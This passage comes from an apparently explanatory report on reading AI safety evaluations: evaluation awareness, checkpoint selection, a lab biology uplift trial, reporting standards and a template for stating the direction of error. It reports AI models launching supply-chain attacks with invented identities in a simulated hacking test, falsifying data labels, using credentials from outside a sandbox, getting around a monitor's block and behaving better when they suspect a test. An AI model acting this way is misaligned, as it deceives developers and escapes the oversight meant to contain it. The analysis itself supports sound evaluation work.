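Such carelessness may have inflated the result of AISI's simulated hacking test, in which Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs (0.4% with clearer instructions). Some of the attacks were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust.

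Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the setting is simulated, the 12% rate greatly overstates how often it would attack real projects. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits. A model that is willing to attack fake targets is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real ones for fake, so readers can't dismiss the 12% rate or rely on it as an upper bound. AISI was running follow-up experiments to measure the effect.

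Apollo's results could err in the opposite direction. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The prompts in the 20,000 control runs mentioned earlier explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems. At the ordinary rate, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of those runs. It did so in none, which suggests that the explanation made a difference.

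Across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest included a statement that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that, given the short period and the high evaluation awareness, the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether Astra is aligned.

Suppose Astra behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test. The rate in the remaining runs would be:

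rate when unaware = observed rate ÷ share of runs in which the model was unaware

If Astra was unaware in 49.4% of runs, the rate of misbehavior in those runs could be as high as 0.17% ÷ 0.494, or 0.34%, which is still low. But Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may have been aware more often than was measured. If Astra recognized the test in 99% of runs, the rate in the other 1% could be as high as 17%. Apollo's caution is therefore reasonable, even though the level of awareness it measured couldn't by itself hide much misbehavior.

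The same problem is more extreme for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. In separate tests by AISI, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the 96% also applied to the sandbox test, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, it could have broken out in 78% of the remaining cases (3.1 ÷ 4). Nobody has shown that this happened, but 3.1% can't be a safe upper bound on how often the model would break out when it believes the situation is real.

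Testers can compare runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra voiced this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. On the tasks where neither model voiced it, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. So voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's lead, though awareness that the models didn't voice still could.

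OpenAI also checked the simulation's realism by showing Sol the simulated version of a task next to the original and having it judge which was real. Sol picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Astra may be better than Sol at spotting a simulation, however.

### Choosing the checkpoint that passes

Developers usually run the same safety tests on many checkpoints during training and use the results to decide what to fix and which checkpoint to release. If they continue until a checkpoint passes, the released model is certain to have passed, so its score is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a single test.

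Part of the problem is luck. Suppose every checkpoint misbehaves 3% of the time and the test has 100 runs. One checkpoint has about a 5% chance of a clean result, which is why the 3/n rule gives 3% as the upper limit. But if the developer tests 20 checkpoints, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 62%. Someone who sees only the selected checkpoint's zero will wrongly think it rules out a rate of 3% or more.

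Training a model in response to the tests is a bigger problem, because the model can learn to behave well in the test cases but not elsewhere. A deceptive model that recognized the tests would also pass them. In both cases, repeating the same tests would give the same reassuring result.

Researchers who worked on Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 responded to this criticism by saying that they hadn't trained the model to pass a fixed set of alignment tests, and that when they had used one test heavily to guide training, they gave more weight to others. They acknowledged that the separation wasn't strict. They also argued that testing many checkpoints can be reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. This argument is fair, but outsiders can rely on it only if the developer also publishes the results for the rejected checkpoints.

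A held-out test, which the developer doesn't use to train or select the model, removes the effect of luck. In the example above, 100 new runs on the winning checkpoint would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The test stops being held out once the developer retrains the model in response to a failure, so the next version needs a new test.

OpenAI built two of its Astra tests after training had finished. One measured how often a model tried to get around a second model's decision to block a command as unsafe. Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, which involved barriers such as access errors, Astra had the 19% failure rate mentioned earlier. These results are better evidence of general improvement than results from tests that guided training. But they don't solve the problem of test awareness, since a model that recognizes tests can recognize new ones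 too. OpenAI also now requires new models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely, a sensible precaution that means every model in wide use there will have passed.

### A null result from the laboratory

A null result is a comparison in which researchers find no statistically significant difference. One of the most important for AI safety comes from Active Site, a research organization that tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

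The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

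The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The interval includes no effect, but it also includes AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have distinguished between these possibilities, so it does not show that AI fails to help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were far harder than expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, an 80% chance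 of detecting a doubling of the rate would have required around 300 people in each group.

Other results from the trial lean toward a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

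Whether the null result is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. An upper limit of about 2.6 is reassuring to someone worried about a tenfold increase in novices' success, but not to someone who considers a doubling unacceptable, because the interval includes it. The limit is also a ratio, so the number of additional successes depends on how many people try. If a million people tried, an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 17% would mean more than 100,000 additional successes.

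Even the limit of 2.6 applies only to the models and users in the trial. Many participants used the AI poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyze. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users could do better. But the trial removed filters that the public versions of the models had, and the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

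Results on computer-based tasks can be very different from results in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed those without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks. This is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. The benchmark gains probably overstate how much AI helped novices in the laboratory in 2025, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

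OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies may change that conclusion. A trial could justify removing the precaution if the top of its interval were below the level of concern for a model as capable as Astra, but another small trial with no significant difference would not be enough.

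## Reporting a result so that its direction is explicit

The people who run an evaluation know more about its distortions than a reader can usually find out. They know how long they spent on the prompts, how often the model refused and whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out. Anyone writing or commissioning a report should therefore state the direction of each important result. Some proposed standards for evaluation reports come close to requiring this, but none requires an overall statement of direction.

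### What the existing proposals ask for

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI tells outside evaluators to say which of three kinds of claim their test supports, because each kind needs a different setup.

| Claim | Setup it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do this when someone gets the best out of it | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack within a defined budget |
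| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses |

A setup that suits one claim can be wrong for another. For example, if every model runs in the same simple harness, the ranking may be fair even though all the scores are too low.

The playbook also lists five hazards: reward hacking, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks. Broken tasks are ones that even a capable model can't pass, for example because a file is missing or the scorer requires a detail that isn't in the instructions. They usually lower a score. Evaluators who check for all five hazards have most of what they need to state a direction, but OpenAI doesn't ask them to combine their findings into one verdict.

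OpenAI's playbook says to call a score a lower-bound estimate if performance is still improving, but it has no label for a score that has levelled off. It also lists estimating "a capability ceiling" among the claims an evaluation can make. Readers could easily mistake any flat curve for a ceiling, so "no further gain from this method" would be a safer description.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under one criterion, a report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example, a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60%, the level of human novices, is therefore strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill,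 but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it has that skill.

This comes very close to stating a direction. The test in the example probably overstates practical skill, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is inconclusive. However, a report can meet the criterion by listing its thresholds, without stating which way the score is likely to be wrong.

Other STREAM criteria would help a reader estimate how large a distortion is. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report results under different test conditions, and to predict how much better elicitation might raise performance over the next three to six months. In another of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 63.7% with a better harness, a larger budget and the best of five answers. The 16.4-point gap suggests how far the standard score may understate what a determined user could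 get, though some of the gap comes from picking the best answer.

Three more proposals take the form of cards, which are short summaries with standard fields. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose reporting who the evaluators were, who paid them, what access they had, who reviewed their work, what they assumed and what limits their methods had. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) ask developers to link each score to its benchmark, scoring method and prompts, and to give outsiders a way to challenge a claim.

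The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* by Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) draw on public records automatically, so nobody has to fill in a new form. Their plain-language view has a "Main caveat" field that could state the direction of a result, but a single caveat can't suit every reader, because it applies to a whole benchmark and direction depends on what each reader uses a result for.

These proposals also give the least guidance on the results that the public is most likely to misread, such as blackmail rates. STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and propensities.

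### How published reports measure up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which all three researchers had helped write. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what the reports left out, not whether the companies broke a rule.

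Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and saying what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. These omissions make direction hard to judge, because readers can't tell how far a score might understate the model's ability or how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion.

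A missing detail about a test's format can change what its results suggest. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later used its harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format raised both scores but may have hidden the difference between the models. If so, it overstated each model's skill but understated the progress between them, and a report that gave only the first direction would have misled readers about the comparison.

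Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier versions of Gemini. Reed and colleagues added the human scores that the company had left out. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, which favors the model in that comparison. Even so, the results look considerably less reassuring with the human scores than they did in the chart.

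Reports by outside evaluators have gaps too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from developers and outside organizations on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average of 0.86. The reports scored fairly well on acknowledging limitations (1.30) but badly on stating assumptions (0.56) and describing the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). Access matters a great deal for judging a result's direction, because a tester with three days and no access to the model's reasoning has probably missed more than one with both time and access.

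Ghosh and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. An undisclosed difference in setup can therefore change a conclusion, though some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores sampling error.

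A report can also include the right facts and still leave the wrong impression. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model also got worse at resisting prompt injections and at handling self-harm risks. Anthropic reported all this, but in Simula's view "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula found comparable setbacks in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

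Simula's criticism is fair, since many readers will see only the headline. But the headline "seven times as likely" could also mislead, because it would fit both a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70%. A good summary would mention the setback and give both rates. Simula also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, though it credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than its competitors did.

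### What laws and official guidance require

The EU goes furthest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

The Future of Life Institute notes that elicitation methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. A skilled attacker might retrain a model or spend thousands of dollars on one task, while an ordinary customer will do neither. A developer that tests for both should say which one each score represents, because a good estimate of what a customer can get the model to do is only a lower bound on what an attacker can.

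The Code also requires developers to show that their results are sound for the conditions tested, carry over to the real world and can be reproduced by others. It requires safety margins too, which METR (2025) includes in an example safety framework based largely on the Code. The margins must allow for, among other things, weak elicitation, which makes the danger look smaller.

The Code comes closer than any other official text to requiring a statement of direction, but it applies the margin to the decision about a risk and doesn't require a label on each result. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

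NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralizing. This is good advice, but following it doesn't show readers whether a score is more likely to be too high or too low.

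The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on the NIST draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, safeguard evaluations or propensity evaluations. Its use of "upper bound" could also seriously confuse readers. It describes an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts to measure "the upper bound of a model's capability", meaning the model's best performance. The resulting score is normally a lower bound on that performance, since another prompt might do better. A reader who sees "upper bound" beside the score could conclude that the model can't score higher. It is safer to write "our best attempt to find the model's maximum, which may be higher".

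The same guide warns that elicitation can also overstate a model's general ability. An evaluator who tries hundreds of prompts on the same questions may find one that happens to suit only those questions. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another avoids this problem.

State laws require less detail. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law specifies how thorough elicitation must be, how to express uncertainty or how large a safety margin to leave. A developer that knowingly presented a lower bound as proof of safety might violate California's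 ban, but the law doesn't explicitly address that case.

### Precedents from medicine and climate science

Drug companies have to publish side-effect rates from clinical trials, whose conditions differ from ordinary medical practice. US drug labels usually introduce those rates with a standard sentence saying that trial conditions vary widely, so doctors can't directly compare the rates for two drugs, and that the rates "may not reflect the rates observed in practice". The warning works partly because it is right beside the numbers.

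One weakness of the sentence is that it is nearly identical on every label and doesn't indicate whether the rate in practice is likely to be higher or lower. OpenAI's warning that Astra's error rates on harmful requests don't represent average traffic is better, because OpenAI also explains that it chose conversations its models had handled badly. A reader can work out from this that the ordinary rates are probably lower. OpenAI could have made the direction explicit by adding "and are probably much higher than the rates in ordinary use".

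A label that leaves out the direction can mislead readers, as one did in climate science. RCP8.5 is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate scientists adopted for modelling around 2010. The 8.5 measures extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, and a non-specialist cannot tell from it how likely the pathway is. Many studies and news stories treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", or what would happen without new climate policies. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this was misleading and that people should stop presenting a worst case as the most likely outcome.

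The 2011 paper that described the pathway in detail also used the phrase "business as usual", so journalists weren't the only ones responsible. Other researchers have defended RCP8.5 because it closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2020. Both sides can be right, because a pathway can be a good estimate of emissions so far and a worst case for the end of the century. The disagreement is partly about the target quantity, which isn't clear from the name.

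AI developers can prevent misreadings by putting the test conditions in the name of a result. Readers may assume that a "harassment rate" describes ordinary use, so a rate measured on hard prompts is clearer as "failure rate on hard harassment prompts". The name matters more than a footnote because people repeat the name when they quote the number.

### A template for stating direction

The five-part template below draws on these proposals and precedents, but it is new and no standards body has adopted it. It is meant for any result that appears in a summary or supports a decision.

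| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | What the reader wants to know, including who is using or attacking the model and how many attempts they get |
| Test conditions | The model version, safeguards, harness, budget, number of attempts, scoring rule and sample |
| Direction | "Probably a lower bound", "probably an upper bound", "typical-case estimate" or "direction unknown", always as an amount of danger |
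| Known distortions | The sign and size of each one, and whether the size is measured, calculated or a guess |
| Decisions | One decision that the result supports and one that it doesn't |

A typical-case estimate, like a result of unknown direction, can be too high or too low, but it also needs some evidence that its errors are modest, such as a record of past forecasts.

The next table fills in the template for three results: Astra's score on virology troubleshooting, its failure rate against Gray Swan's prompt injections, and the forecast of how often GPT-5.5 breaks OpenAI's rules on harassment. As before, a minus sign means the danger looks smaller than it is. The table abbreviates the conditions, and a real entry should also give the model version and the budget.

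| Part | Virology score: 55.8% | Attack success rate: 8.5% | Harassment rate: 0.056% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The best score a skilled user could get from Astra on questions like these | The share of scenarios in which an attacker who learns from failure succeeds within 150 attempts | The share of the model's turns in ordinary ChatGPT use that break the rules |
| Test conditions | 322 questions; refusals count as failures | 1,810 curated attacks; at least one success in 15 attempts | New replies to past conversations; an AI grader; the model without ChatGPT's other protections |
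| Direction | Probably a lower bound | Probably a lower bound, if people have confirmed the successes | Typical-case estimate |
| Known distortions | Refusals: minus, up to 7.3 points (calculated). Weak elicitation: minus, size unknown | Too few attempts: minus, up to about 50 points (calculated). Attacks that don't adapt: minus, size unknown. False alarms: plus, size unknown | Low forecasts for earlier models: minus, a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 (measured). Missing protections: plus, size unknown |
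| Supports | Treating Astra as above OpenAI's 31% threshold | Keeping other protections around an agent that reads untrusted pages | Planning how many reviewers to hire |
| Doesn't support | Estimating how much Astra helps a novice in a laboratory | Letting that agent handle passwords unsupervised | Predicting what happens when a user tries to provoke abuse |

The attack success rate should be reported with its condition because, with 15 attempts per scenario, a judge that occasionally mistook a failed attack for a success could produce the whole 8.5%. Once people have checked the apparent successes, that distortion disappears, and the remaining distortions all shift the rate in the same direction.

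The label depends on the target quantity. As an estimate of how often Astra follows a malicious instruction while browsing ordinary websites, 8.5% is almost certainly far too high, because few pages contain an expert attack and none gets 15 tries at the same visit. A developer that expects both kinds of reader should state the direction for each.

The full entry can go in an appendix, but the direction should appear wherever the number does, including the executive summary and the press release. One sentence is usually enough:

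- Astra scored 55.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, and a skilled user could probably get more out of it.
- Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, and more persistent ones would probably succeed in more.
- About 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary use would break the harassment rules, but forecasts for earlier models were too low by a factor of nearly two.

### Objections to the template

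Many results are distorted in both directions, so evaluators may often have to write "direction unknown". The template would be of little use if most entries read that way, but evaluators can often separate the distortions by scoring the same runs in two ways. METR did this for GPT-5.4, whose time horizon was about 13 hours with cheating allowed and 6 hours without. Each number has a clearer direction than a compromise between them would. OpenAI recommends showing which successes an evaluator disqualified and why, which lets readers redo the calculation if they disagree. When the distortions can't be separated, "direction unknown" is still useful because it warns readers not to treat the score as a bound.

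Listing the size of each distortion can also give false precision, because the size is often a guess and a guess looks like a measurement once it is in a table. Evaluators using the template therefore state the basis for each size and can enter "unknown". They also shouldn't add up guessed sizes to produce a corrected score that looks precise.

The decision often doesn't depend on the exact size of the error. Astra's virology score is almost 25 points above the threshold, so even if leaked questions had inflated it by 20 points, it would still be above. It is usually easier to work out how large an error would change the decision than to estimate the error itself. Doing so also identifies the results that need more work. If a score is only 2 points above a threshold, the evaluators need to measure the error properly before anyone relies on the result.

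The labels involve judgment, so two evaluators might choose different ones for the same result. McCaslin and colleagues had five people apply a late draft of STREAM to two model reports, then clarified the wording. The template here hasn't had even that much testing. A company that adopted it should have two people label each result separately and publish any disagreement they can't resolve.

Disclosure is a harder problem, because explaining why a score is too low can show people how to raise it. If a developer writes that its testers never tried attacks in a particular language, attackers will know where to start. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving hazardous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The template makes this fairly easy, since "incomplete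 coverage of attacks: minus, details withheld" gives the direction without revealing which attacks were not tested.

This arrangement requires the public to trust the independent body, and a developer could use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing details. But a developer rarely has a good security reason to hide whether a distortion raised or lowered a result, because attackers already assume that tests miss things.

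Some developers will object that they don't have time. Companies often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and McCaslin and colleagues note that some safety teams have had only days or hours to interpret results before a release. Ghosh and colleagues add that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate existing work and have not caught on. A requirement to complete five fields for each of several hundred results would probably fail for the same reasons.

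Limiting the template to results that appear in the summary or support a decision keeps the work manageable. If a system card has 40 such results and each entry takes half an hour, the total is 20 hours, which is very little compared with the testing. Most of the information should already exist, because a team should know what safeguards were active and how many attempts it allowed. Measuring the distortions can be expensive, but the template doesn't require it for every result, and a team can enter "unknown" instead.

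The most serious objection is that people may mistake complete reporting for good testing. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that admitted and justified having no independent review. Similarly, a developer could fill in every part of the template for a test that measures nothing useful.

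No form can prevent this, but later evidence can prove a stated direction wrong, which is an advantage over most other disclosures. Suppose a developer labels 50 scores as lower bounds. The labels deserve a good deal of trust if stronger testing over the next year raises 48 of the scores and shows that contamination had inflated the other two, but not if 20 turn out to have been inflated. OpenAI did this kind of check when it compared its harassment forecasts with the rates after release. The comparison revealed a consistent error that no reader could have found in the original reports.

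Such a record takes time to build and depends on someone running and publishing the later tests. It also can't show that the developer chose the wrong target quantity. For a decision that has to be made now, somebody outside the company still needs to examine the test itself, including a sample of its questions and transcripts.
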